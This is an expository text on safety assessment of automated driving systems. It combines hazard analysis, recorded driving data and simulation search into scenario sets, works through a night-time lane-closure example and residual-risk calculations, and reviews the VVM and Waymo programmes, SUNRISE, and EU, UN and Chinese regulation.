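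Developers can also test for a gap shared by all their methods by taking a failure that another company has reported, such as a car driving between cones into a closed lane, and trying to express it in each method. If the ontology has no term for a partly closed lane, the database no field for it and the simulator no cones, they have found a gap without waiting for their own vehicles to expose it. However, when methods keep separate vocabularies, the same danger will appear under different names, and someone has to recognise it before the results can go into a common set.

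## Combining the methods in one process

The simplest way to build a common set is to pool the scenarios from each method. Experts contribute the situations they thought of, data analysts those they extracted from recordings, and engineers the failures they found in their searches. Pooling makes the set larger but doesn't change how each method works.

In a chain, the results of one method become the input of the next. Expert analysis supplies the factors that matter and the reasons they are dangerous. Recorded data supply the range of each factor, the correlations between factors, and the exposure. A search then finds the boundary between the combinations the ADS can handle and those it can't. When engineers trace a failure to its cause, they add that cause to the analysis as a new factor, which turns the chain into a loop. Many published combinations cover only part of the loop. For example,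 Zhou's Apollo study used ranges from crash videos in a search, and in KG-ASG a language model chose the collision before a program selected the paths.

When developers chain methods, each method passes its omissions on to the next, so they also need to check for gaps by running one method separately and comparing its results with the set of scenarios they already have.

### A motorway lane closed by cones at night

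This example follows one danger through the whole loop. The numbers are illustrative. An ADS is driving on a motorway at night, and road workers have closed its lane with a line of cones.

The engineers start with a hazard analysis and apply the guide word "too late" to the function "recognise a closed lane". In the design, they find that the software reports a closed lane only when the camera detects three cones at once, so that a single stray cone doesn't stop the traffic. In the dark, the camera detects cones up to 60 m away. If the cones are $s$ metres apart, the ADS recognises the closure when the first cone is $60 - 2s$ metres ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², it needs

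$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{16}$$

metres to stop from speed $v$. The analysis has supplied three factors (darkness, spacing and speed) and a reason why they are dangerous together. It doesn't show which combinations occur on real roads.

In recordings of roadworks, vehicles approach half of the closures at 16 m/s and half at 22 m/s, and the cones are 6 m apart at half of the closures and 12 m apart at the other half. The ADS fails only at the higher speed with the wider spacing. Crews in the recordings use the wider spacing on the faster roads, so the ADS fails at 50% of closures. Treating speed and spacing as independent would give 25%. At one closure in 50, a vehicle has knocked the second cone away, a factor that the engineers had not listed.

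The developer changes the software to recognise a closure from two cones. The table shows how far ahead the first cone is when each version recognises the closure.

| Closure | Distance needed to stop | Three-cone version | Two-cone version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s, cones 6 m apart | 24 m | 48 m | 54 m |
| 16 m/s, second cone missing | 24 m | 42 m | 48 m |
| 22 m/s, cones 12 m apart | 41 m | 36 m (fails) | 48 m |
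| 22 m/s, second cone missing | 41 m | 24 m (fails) | 36 m (fails) |

The new version handles every intact closure in the recordings, but still fails on the faster roads if the second cone is missing. A search over the values between the recorded ones shows that, with cones 12 m apart, the ADS stops in time from speeds of up to 24 m/s if the line is intact, but only up to 20.3 m/s if the second cone is missing.

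The search also varies the rain and the traffic in the next lane, and it finds a failure that nobody had predicted. The ADS stops in time, but spray from a passing lorry hides all the cones except the first. The software stops registering the closure, treats the visible cone as a single obstacle and steers around it into the roadworks.

The engineers trace this failure to software that discards a closure as soon as the cones disappear from view. They return to the hazard analysis and add a new factor, which is that the ADS can lose track of a hazard it has already recognised. They can now consider what else could hide the cones, such as a bend or a dirty lens, and whether the software discards ramp closures in the same way. The data analysts can measure how often lorries pass closures in the rain.

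The data also help to set priorities. If a vehicle encounters a night-time closure of its own lane once every 10,000 km, it encounters one on a faster road with the second cone missing once every million kilometres. A fleet that drives a million kilometres a day would encounter the second case about once a day.

### The VVM criticality analysis

The German VVM project developed a formal version of this loop for urban traffic. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2021), set out the original method, which reduces the endless variety of traffic to a manageable set of dangerous factors and their causes. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, describe a revised version:

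1. Experts or data analysts propose a "criticality phenomenon", a factor associated with greater danger, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian.
2. They define it formally, so that a program can recognise it in different sources of data.
3. They check whether criticality metrics are worse when it is present. If not, they refine the phenomenon or drop it.
4. Unless an existing causal model already explains it, they draw a new one and test it against data, using the method by Koopmann and colleagues described earlier.
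5. Where they need more evidence, they write scenarios that contain the phenomenon and simulate them.

The process uses expert knowledge, the literature, crash records, recorded driving and simulation to produce a catalogue of phenomena, causal models and scenarios. These outputs apply to a whole class of vehicles, not to one particular ADS.

The experts first listed 166 phenomena relevant to human traffic. Analysts then looked for them in 15,417 urban crashes from GIDAS, the German in-depth crash database, and found 116. The other 50 may not have occurred in those crashes, or the database may have no suitable field for them. The published breakdown also includes 94 crashes that contained none of the phenomena, which are a good place to look for missing factors. There may be more such crashes, because the counts in the breakdown add up to 12,997 instead of 15,417. A later catalogue contains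 299 phenomena, 108 of them labelled as relevant to perception.

Crash records also helped the project to rank the phenomena by risk. If $C$ is a phenomenon and $A$ a crash,

$$P(C)\,P(A \mid C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A).$$

Crash records and total mileage give the crash rate. For occlusion, where something blocks the view, the rate is 189 injury crashes per billion kilometres. Analysts also need recordings of ordinary driving to tell whether occlusion is common and slightly dangerous or rare and very dangerous.

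The project also simulated 100,000 versions of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, varying the speeds, parked vehicles, road grip and fog. On one metric, average criticality rose as the researchers combined poor visibility, occlusion and low grip, and was highest with all three. Each combination they compared used only the top or bottom fifth of each of the three ranges, so it contained only about 800 of the 100,000 runs if the values were evenly spread.

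These results show that experts and crash records each contributed something the other lacked, but not how many faults the method would find in an actual ADS. Neurohr and colleagues also planned to derive countermeasures from the causal models and test them, but developed this step only in theory because of the effort involved.

The project's overall method also checks the model of the ODD against real traffic. *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) says developers should try to describe recorded driving with the model. If a recording can't be described, the model has a gap. In the lane-closure example, a model that allows only evenly spaced cones could not describe a closure with the second cone missing.

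### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Waymo's collision-avoidance programme combines scenarios from several sources and checks the combined set against road tests. It covers situations in which another road user does something surprising and the ADS has to brake or swerve urgently. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used the programme before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

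Engineers systematically combine road users, positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls, then remove combinations that fall outside the ODD or can't lead to a conflict. They add factors that might affect the ADS, such as low sun, slopes and hidden objects. National crash databases help them find crash types missing from their list of combinations. Naturalistic driving studies, dashcam videos and Waymo's own recordings supply realistic speeds and accelerations.

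For the new service areas, the team started with its scenarios from Chandler, Arizona, and removed those that didn't apply, such as those involving roundabouts. It then compared recordings from the old and new areas. Urgent conflicts were too rare to compare directly, so the team looked for ordinary situations that might lead to them. Places with more than 20 pedestrians in a ten-second period were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. The engineers therefore devised additional scenarios in which a pedestrian suddenly leaves a crowd and steps into the vehicle's path.

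The final set had more than 13,000 concrete scenarios in 35 groups. Waymo runs them all in simulation, mostly with sensor data recorded on a test track. Engineers can change the other road users' positions and speeds in these recordings to make a conflict more urgent. Before each launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies. It requires the simulation to show at least as many collisions as the track tests.

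To pass, the ADS has to do at least as well as the model of a sober, attentive driver described earlier. Waymo compares collisions and serious-injury events within each group, so good results with cars can't offset poor results with cyclists. The ADS met the standard for both cities.

The best published evidence for combining methods comes from the check against road tests. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 events in which a safety driver had taken over, a simulation showed that the ADS would otherwise have collided, and another road user had caused the conflict. The existing set, which was based on expert analysis, crash records and naturalistic driving, did not cover 106 of these events (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways.

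Kusano and colleagues believe that this feedback makes the set converge on a representative one. One review can't confirm that. A series of reviews would give stronger evidence if the share of events the set doesn't cover fell from one review to the next. Kusano and colleagues don't report what resources it took to find the 106 events.

The programme does not test some kinds of danger, such as sensor failures, and leaves them to Waymo's other methods. It also omits closed lanes, because they involve no surprising move by another road user. An ADS could therefore pass all 13,000 scenarios and still drive between the cones into a closed lane.

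### SUNRISE and linked databases

Many organisations collect scenarios from a single country or region and store them in their own formats. The European research project SUNRISE tried to make such collections usable together. It ran from September 2022 to August 2025 with a budget of €13.5 million, according to ERTICO's project profile, *SUNRISE*.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a process in which the user starts with an ODD and a list of requirements. A "federation layer" connects separate databases through a common interface and searches them for relevant scenarios, which come from expert knowledge, crashes or everyday driving. The user then turns the scenarios into concrete tests, assigns each test to simulation, a track or the road, and uses the results as evidence in a safety case.

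Each database connects only to the federation layer, so ten databases need ten connections instead of the 45 needed to link every pair. A follow-up project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios cover the ODD, and a record of each search so that others can reconstruct it.

*Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the process to a lorry reversing its trailer up to a loading dock. The researchers worked through every stage from requirements to safety argument, using a simulator, a scale model and a full-size lorry. However, they used a stand-in for the scenario database and did not aim to validate the driving function. The study shows that a team can carry out the process but provides no evidence that linked databases reveal more failures than a single one.

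It is also unclear how much pooling happens in practice. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the SUNRISE platform gives access to a growing number of databases. A 2026 call for research proposals, also on CORDIS, still describes integrating scenario databases as a future result.

### Reconciling vocabularies and merging duplicates

The same danger, a vehicle in the closed lane, might appear as "collision with work-zone object" in a crash database, "cones not grouped" in a test log, and "left permitted lane" in search results. A program cannot reliably merge these entries by comparing their wording.

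In VVM, an analyst links each source's terms to a shared ontology and records whether each term has the same meaning as the shared one or is narrower or broader. For example, "traffic cone" is narrower than "temporary lane marking". The analyst should keep the original wording, because a later reader may need it to correct a wrong link. If a term has no counterpart, someone should review it instead of filing it under "other", since it may describe a factor that the ontology lacks.

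A common file format makes scenarios easier to exchange but doesn't guarantee that they make sense. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a file can follow the rules of OpenSCENARIO, a widely used simulation format, and still describe two vehicles driving through each other.

Once the descriptions are comparable, a program can calculate how different two scenarios are and flag likely duplicates. Someone then has to decide which differences matter for the particular ADS. De Gelder and colleagues note, for example, that a description needs to include the colour of the vehicle ahead only if the system's response depends on it. In the lane-closure example, scenarios with spacings of 11.9 m and 12 m are nearly always duplicates. A closure with the second cone missing may differ from an intact one in only one parameter, but the two have to stay separate because the ADS fails in one and passes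 in the other.

It is therefore safer to merge scenarios only if they are similar and the ADS behaves the same way in each for the same reason. The merged entry should keep a typical case, at least one case near the failure boundary, and links to all the originals. When the software changes, engineers should rerun some of the originals, because scenarios that were equivalent for the old version may not be for the new one.

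Merging also affects estimates of frequency. A crash that appears in both a police database and an in-depth study would count twice if nobody noticed. Even within one source, categories overlap. In the VVM analysis, crashes with at least serious injuries occurred 70.3 times per billion kilometres when road users' planned paths crossed, and 32.6 times when something blocked the view. Adding these gives 102.9, but 27.6 of the crashes involved both, so the correct total is

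$$70.3 + 32.6 - 27.6 = 75.3.$$

Scenarios chosen for testing should not count towards exposure. For example, Waymo's 13,000 scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues do not use them to estimate a crash rate.

### When the results conflict

Different methods sometimes produce conflicting results for the same scenario. A majority vote is a bad way to resolve the conflict, because the methods may measure different things. Crash records from human drivers might suggest that closed lanes are fairly safe at night, while a search finds that the ADS drives into them. Both results can be right, since people also react to flashing arrows and the brake lights ahead. For a decision about the ADS, the search result matters more, provided the failure is real.

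If a simulation and a track test give different results, engineers should look for the assumption that differs between them. Suppose the two-cone version passes in simulation at 22 m/s with cones 12 m apart, but fails on the track. The engineers measure the real camera's range and find that it detects cones at only 50 m, not the 60 m assumed in the simulation, so the ADS recognises the closure at 38 m but needs 41 m to stop. They have to correct the camera model and rerun every night-time scenario that depends on it, including those that passed.

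Two metrics can also give conflicting results for the same run. In the VVM simulations, some cars stopped directly in front of the pedestrian crossing without hitting anyone. These runs scored as almost maximally critical on one metric because the car and the pedestrian ended up so close, but they didn't stand out on another. A developer looking for scenarios to study can keep every run that stands out on either metric. To set a pass mark, the developer first has to decide whether such a stop is acceptable.

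Rules alone could not settle a conflict in the results for one Waymo release. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new version collided more often in simulation than the previous one, although it still met the standard. Kusano and colleagues found that the new version braked earlier and harder, while the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes. This may well have been right, but developers should record the reasons for such a decision along with the verdict, because it is otherwise easy to explain away an inconvenient result.

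### Dividing a limited test budget

Some tests provide little information because nearly every driver would pass them or nobody could. Waymo therefore looks for scenarios that separate good responses from poor ones. Its engineers vary the reaction time of the model driver and check whether its failure rate changes significantly within each group. Suppose the model fails in 10% of 100 scenarios at its normal reaction time and in 14% when it reacts more slowly. The test statistic is

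$$z = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 / 100}} = 1.33,$$

which is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the group needs more scenarios. With the same failure rates in 400 scenarios, $z$ would be 2.67, which is enough.

A developer who wants to estimate the total risk should divide the runs differently. Op den Camp and de Gelder calculate risk as exposure times crash probability times the severity of the consequences, added up over all scenarios in the ODD. For scenario group $i$, let $e_i$ be the exposure, $h_i$ the average harm per crash and $p_i$ the crash probability. By a standard result in statistics, a fixed number of runs gives the most precise estimate of total risk if each group's share is proportional to

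$$e_i h_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Suppose a vehicle encounters 100 closed lanes per million kilometres and crashes in 2% of them, with an average harm of 1. It encounters 0.1 wrong-way drivers over the same distance and crashes in half of those cases, with an average harm of 20. The formula gives 14 for the closed lanes and 1 for the wrong-way drivers, so out of 1,500 runs, 1,400 should go to closed lanes and 100 to wrong-way drivers.

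The crash probabilities are unknown at the start, so the developer needs a small pilot run for each group. A group with no crashes in the pilot would get no further runs under the formula, so every group needs a minimum number of runs. The formula also allocates nothing to dangers that nobody has listed, so part of the budget must go to exploration, such as new hazard analyses, searches over wider ranges and reviews of road data. The published accounts of VVM, Waymo's programme and SUNRISE include no experiment that shows how large that part should be.

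Within the exploration budget, it makes sense to compare methods by the number of new causes they find per euro. Suppose a search costs €20,000 and finds 200 failures, which engineers trace to four causes, one of them new. A workshop costs €10,000 and finds three possible causes, and tests confirm that two are real and new. The workshop finds four times as many new causes per euro, even though the search finds far more failures.

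Even this comparison depends on the order in which the methods are used. The first method can find the easy causes, leaving only the rest for the next. If the workshop had come after a year of expert analysis, it might have found nothing new. Waymo's count of 106 uncovered events also depends on order, because it measures what road testing added to that particular set at that time.

The experiment with separate teams proposed in the previous section would be a fair test of combining methods if every team had the same budget and some teams divided theirs among the families of methods. The published accounts of the three processes include no such test. They provide good evidence that a second source can fill gaps left by the first, but not that a combination finds more faults than the best single method on the same budget.

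## Judging whether the scenario set is sufficient for a safety case

At some point the developer has to stop searching for scenarios and put them, with the test results, into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor, such as an engineer at a government approval authority, has to decide whether the scenario set supports that argument. Nobody has a complete list of dangers to check the set against, so the assessor has to compare it with the ODD description, recorded traffic and a limit on the remaining risk.

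### Coverage of the ODD description

Suppose an ODD description has five attributes with 18 values in total: four types of road, four light conditions, three levels of rain, five speed bands, and roadworks that are either present or absent. Five tests are enough to include every value at least once, because each test uses one value of every attribute and no attribute has more than five. The developer can then truthfully report 100% coverage of the values in the ODD.

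However, the values also form 127 pairs and 480 full combinations. Five tests cover at most 50 of the pairs and about 1% of the full combinations. An assessor should therefore check what a coverage figure counts before considering how high it is. Combinatorial testing, described earlier, can cover all the pairs with few tests. The developer may also remove combinations that can't occur, but should give a reason for each, because a combination removed by mistake will be left out of every later count.

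Even full coverage of the combinations leaves out any attribute missing from the description. A combination also counts as covered after a single test, but on a dark motorway with roadworks, for example, the ADS may stop in time when the cones are 6 m apart and fail to when they are 12 m apart.

### Measuring volume

Within one combination, volume-based evaluation treats the parameter ranges of a logical scenario as the sides of a box and measures how much of the box the tests account for, or how much of it leads to failure.

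In the closing-car example, with the speeds fixed at 16 and 8 m/s, the gap ranges from 10 to 50 m and the glare lasts 0 to 3 seconds. The box is a rectangle with an area of 40 × 3 = 120. The simple ADS that holds its speed while it can't see crashes whenever the glare lasts at least $(d-4)/8$ seconds, where $d$ is the gap in metres. The crash scenarios form a triangle with an area of 20.25, so the ADS fails in 17% of the box.

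Most glare on the road is much shorter than that. If its duration follows the exponential distribution used earlier, with a mean of 0.174 seconds, and all gaps are equally common, the ADS fails in only 0.05% of such encounters. This weighted figure belongs in a risk estimate, but the unweighted one is still a useful warning because a change in traffic or weather could make the conditions in which the ADS fails more common.

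Nobody can draw this triangle for a real ADS, so developers have to assume that an ADS that passes one test would also pass in similar scenarios. If each test covers a tenth of every parameter's range, ten tests cover one parameter, 1,000 cover three, and ten billion cover ten. It sometimes helps to argue from the direction of a change, since an ADS that stops behind a car 20 m ahead should also stop behind one 30 m ahead. No such argument works for the height of the sun, as the earlier detector example shows.

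### Completeness of the recorded data

Exposure figures and parameter ranges often come from recorded traffic, so the assessor needs to know whether the developer has recorded enough. For exposure, the number of sightings matters more than the number of hours. If a situation occurs $k$ times in the recordings, the relative error of its estimated frequency is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 50% after four sightings and 10% after 100. A developer who has recorded two wrong-way drivers in 5,000 hours can estimate their frequency only roughly.

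Ranges taken from recorded driving can also be too narrow. Suppose the recordings contain 999 cut-ins, and engineers use the shortest gap among them as the lower limit. If the next cut-in comes from the same traffic, it is as likely as any of the others to have the shortest gap of all 1,000, so the chance that its gap falls below the limit is 1 in 1,000. A fleet that encounters 1,000 cut-ins a day can expect about one with a gap below the tested range on its first day.

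### Estimating the classes that nobody has recorded

The recordings may also lack whole classes of scenario. Analysts can estimate the combined frequency of the missing classes with the Good-Turing method.

Suppose analysts sort 10,000 recorded scenarios into classes, such as "cut-in on a wet road at night", and 40 of the scenarios are the only ones in their class. If a randomly chosen one of the 10,000 had arrived last, it would have belonged to a new class only if it was one of those 40. The chance that the next scenario belongs to a new class is therefore about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

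The same result follows from the class probabilities $p_i$. After $N$ independent scenarios, the expected probability that the next one belongs to an unseen class is

$$E[U_N] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^N,$$

because the vehicle must meet class $i$ next after missing it $N$ times. If $N_1$ is the number of classes seen exactly once, its expected value is

$$E[N_1] = \sum_i N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}.$$

Dividing by $N$ gives the first sum again, except that the exponent is smaller by one. For large $N$ this hardly matters, so

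$$U_N \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

The standard error is roughly $\sqrt{N_1 + 2N_2}/N$, where $N_2$ is the number of classes seen twice. With 30 such classes it is 0.1 percentage points, which puts the true value between about 0.2% and 0.6%. The estimate does not show how many classes are missing. There could be 40, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 4,000, each with a probability of 1 in a million.

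The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent and come from the same traffic that the vehicle will encounter after release. If a fleet passes one closed lane 50 times in a day, the recordings contain 50 entries for a single event, so its class no longer counts as seen once and the estimate is too low. Recordings made in summer or in another city also break the assumption that the traffic is the same.

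The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts divide the classes. With a few dozen broad classes, hardly any would occur only once in 10,000 scenarios, and the estimate would be close to zero even though a ladder could still be missing. If the classes distinguish speeds to the nearest 0.1 m/s, nearly every scenario is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The analysts should fix the classes before they count, choose distinctions that matter to the ADS, and report the estimate at several levels of detail.

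Engineers can test the estimate on new data. About four of the next 1,000 scenarios should belong to classes missing from the first 10,000. If 15 do, at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

Unrecorded classes may still cause most of the harm even if the chance of encountering one is only 0.4%, because the developer has been able to find and fix failures in the recorded classes but has tested the others only by luck. If an average scenario from an unrecorded class does 249 times as much harm as one from a recorded class, the two groups cause the same total harm. At 1,000 times as much, the unrecorded classes cause 80% of the harm. More recording reduces the chance slowly. If the number of classes seen once stays at 40, the developer needs 100,000 recorded scenarios to bring it down to 0.04%.

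### Adding up the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has fixed the known problems. For scenario class $i$, let $e_i$ be its exposure per hour, $p_i$ the probability that the ADS crashes in it, and $s_i$ the average number of deaths per crash. With an allowance $A$ for classes nobody has identified, the residual risk is

$$R = \sum_i e_i\,p_i\,s_i + A.$$

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. At 25 mph, this limit equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for human drivers in the United States in 2013.

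The example below uses invented values for four classes. The developer has run 3,000 random tests each of the first and third classes and 30,000 of the second, all drawn from realistic traffic, without a crash. The rule of three used for crash-free miles gives an upper limit on the crash probability of 3/3,000 for the first and third classes and 3/30,000 for the second.

| Scenario class | Exposure per hour | Crash probability | Deaths per crash | Deaths per hour |
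|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower car ahead in low sun | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.25 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Closed lane at night | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wrong-way driver, untested | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | | | 8.25 × 10⁻⁸ |

The developer has no test results for wrong-way drivers, so the cautious assumption is that every encounter ends in a crash. Although the vehicle meets a wrong-way driver only once in ten million hours, this class contributes more to the estimated crash rate than the other three combined.

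The known classes leave 1.75 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of the limit for unrecorded classes. Suppose the vehicle meets 20 scenarios an hour and 0.4% of them, or 0.08 an hour, belong to unrecorded classes. To stay within the limit, no more than about one in 4.6 million of these encounters may end in a death. If the rate were one in 100,000, unrecorded classes would add 8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, eight times the entire limit of 10⁻⁷.

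Proving the one-in-4.6-million figure directly would take about 170 million hours of driving without a death in such an encounter. Before release, the developer can offer only indirect evidence, such as the vehicle's overall record with safety drivers or its ability to slow down when it can't interpret a scene. An assessor can also test the vehicle on scenarios the developer has never seen, but 300 such tests without a crash would show only that the ADS crashes in fewer than about 1% of similar cases.

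Uncertainty about the simulator's accuracy can matter more than all of this. As described earlier, even if a more realistic method finds no errors in 60 simulated passes, about 5% of passes could still be false. If that were the true rate for the pedestrian class, its crash probability would be 0.05 instead of 0.0001, and this class alone would add 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, 50 times the limit. Better validation of the simulator would then be much more useful than another 30,000 simulations.

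### Deciding when to stop

The developer and the assessor should agree on a stopping rule before the results come in, because otherwise the developer can stop after a lucky run. Suppose the rule is to stop after 250 scenarios in a row without a new class. If 0.4% of scenarios still belong to new classes, a run of 250 has a 37% chance of containing none, so the developer would soon satisfy the rule without improving anything. A run of 3,000 without a new class would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

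Two teams can estimate how many causes of failure remain unfound by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 causes, a second team working separately finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all causes, there are 15/0.6 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if both teams miss the same causes for the same reason, for example because their simulators don't include roadworks.

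A reasonable rule would set three conditions. Every gap in ODD coverage must have a stated reason. New classes and new causes must have become rare, including in the results of at least one method that doesn't share the others' parameters. The cautious estimate of residual risk, including its allowances, must be below the limit. If the allowance for unrecorded classes pushes the estimate over the limit, more tests of known scenarios won't help, but the developer can narrow the ODD, improve how the ADS responds to unfamiliar scenes, or start with few vehicles.

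### The EU rules

The EU regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or as valet parking systems. It links critical scenarios to edge cases and operational insufficiencies, and gives low sun shining into cameras as an example. This is narrower than the usual engineering definition.

Manufacturers start from a minimum set of scenarios with prescribed parameters. When another vehicle cuts in, for instance, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

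$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. For a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts, the braking $\beta$ is 6 m/s², the time to start braking $\rho$ is 0.1 seconds, and the time to reach full braking $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds. At the closing speed of 8 m/s in the running example, the limit is 0.92 seconds, or a gap of 7.3 m. A cut-in at 12 m, which the fixed-limit driver model in UN Regulation 157 would excuse, therefore counts as avoidable under the EU rule, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

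For other reasonably foreseeable critical situations, manufacturers must generate their own scenarios and document how they did it. The European Commission describes two approaches, knowledge-based (expert analysis) and data-based (mining recorded data). The regulation doesn't list simulation search as a third, although a search can help choose the concrete values.

Manufacturers must document their method and support their choice of parameters with evidence, such as recordings and crash data. The parameters of critical scenarios should cover reasonably foreseeable values, including those that databases don't yet contain. This coverage is a recommendation rather than an obligation, but the calculation with 999 cut-ins shows why it is sensible.

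The regulation sets no minimum number of scenarios. Authorities may use coverage thresholds to assess the results, but they must choose the thresholds themselves. They examine the manufacturer's argument through spot checks and tests, and simulation can't replace the regulation's own physical tests. The manufacturer must show that the ADS doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The requirement for each scenario prevents a manufacturer from using a good record on motorways to offset extra danger to cyclists.

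The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment of March 2026, leaves these principles for generating scenarios unchanged but adds detailed tests for automated valet parking, with a maximum speed of 30 km/h. A valet parking system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, including those that suddenly cross it, so the time limit for cut-ins doesn't apply. In practice this restricts speed near blind corners, because a car that responds after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 1 m only if it is travelling at about 6 km/h or less.

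### The UN regulation and the Chinese standard

A UN forum approved global rules for ADS on 24 June 2026. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs gives the title of the scenario annex as "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". The title suggests the same order of work as the EU regulation, in which analysts list what the vehicle can encounter in its ODD, determine the right behaviour for each event, and then combine events and conditions into scenarios. For example, if the vehicle ahead stops, the right behaviour is to slow down and stop, and the scenarios include versions of this event in rain, in low sun and on a slope.

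More detail on coverage is due in a separate guidance document. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that assessors judge coverage by four items and the links between them: the operational environment, the vehicle's behaviours, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, no single item is enough on its own. This would rule out a claim of sufficiency based only on the 18 values in the ODD example. For tests of how the ADS hands over or stops after a problem, another proposal encourages manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios, and drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for sample size.

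The proposals also cover the assessor's own confirmatory tests, which could be run in simulation and could take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. The assessor could choose scenarios based on the system description and the claims in the safety case. For example, an assessor who reads that the ADS recognises a closed lane from two cones could test a closure with the second cone missing.

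The regulation may apply before this guidance is adopted. Draft regulation 185 takes effect on the day of its adoption, according to the United Nations notification, and that would be at the end of January 2027. The guidance is up for possible adoption only in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A separate UN task force on exchanging scenario information plans to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026.

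The forum also approved a parallel Global Technical Regulation, intended for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that signatories are expected to begin incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law, but can give notice that they are unable to.

China has gone further than the UN text by adopting a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which require a person ready to take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which must operate without one. China's representative said at a UN meeting that the national rules were based on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed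 provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

Under the Chinese requirements for emergency stops, if the person doesn't take over from a Level 3 system, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A manufacturer therefore needs scenarios with an unresponsive person, a blocked roadside and a failure in the middle of a lane change, all of which a search would omit if it ended when the ADS issues a takeover request.

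### Finding missed scenarios after release

Vehicles in service soon encounter scenarios that the developer missed. By monitoring the fleet, the developer can add these to the scenario set and check the numbers in the safety case. With the values in the residual risk example, a fleet that drives a million hours should encounter about 1,000 closed lanes at night and crash in no more than about one of them. If it encounters 5,000, the exposure estimate was too low, and the calculated risk for that scenario class rises fivefold even if no vehicle has crashed.

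Fleet data depends on which events trigger a recording. The EU regulation requires the ADS to log events such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, system failures and safety stops. A vehicle may trigger none of these when it drives smoothly past a school bus with its stop arm out, as Waymo's did in 2025, or narrowly misses a cyclist it never detected. Manufacturers therefore also need complaints, traffic citations, police reports and random samples of uneventful driving. The regulation allows for this by including data from other sources in its definition of in-service monitoring.

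The size of the fleet determines how much harm a missed scenario can do before anyone discovers it. If the unrecorded classes cause 8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as in the pessimistic case above, a hundred vehicles that each drive ten hours a day for 90 days would cover 90,000 hours and cause an expected 0.07 deaths. Ten thousand vehicles would cause about seven. The smaller fleet would still have a 95% chance of encountering any given danger that occurs once in 30,000 hours, so a developer can learn a good deal before expanding.

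EU law has so far imposed such a limit through its small-series scheme, under which manufacturers may register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year. In 2026, the European Commission decided to lift the limit first for valet parking, where speeds are low.

### The objection that the public becomes part of the experiment

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises the EU's reliance on road testing and monitoring. Regulators can't fully inspect or verify how an ADS behaves in real conditions, Eriksson argues, so they limit the ODD, test overall behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how components work, and move part of the assessment onto the road after approval. Eriksson contends that this removes the boundary between testing and use and makes the public subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory". In Eriksson's view, the approval process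 never resolves the uncertainty, and authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on sale.

The residual risk calculation supports the factual part of this criticism. No developer can drive 170 million hours before release to justify the allowance for unrecorded classes, so some of the evidence can come only from public roads, where pedestrians, unlike passengers, can't decline to take part.

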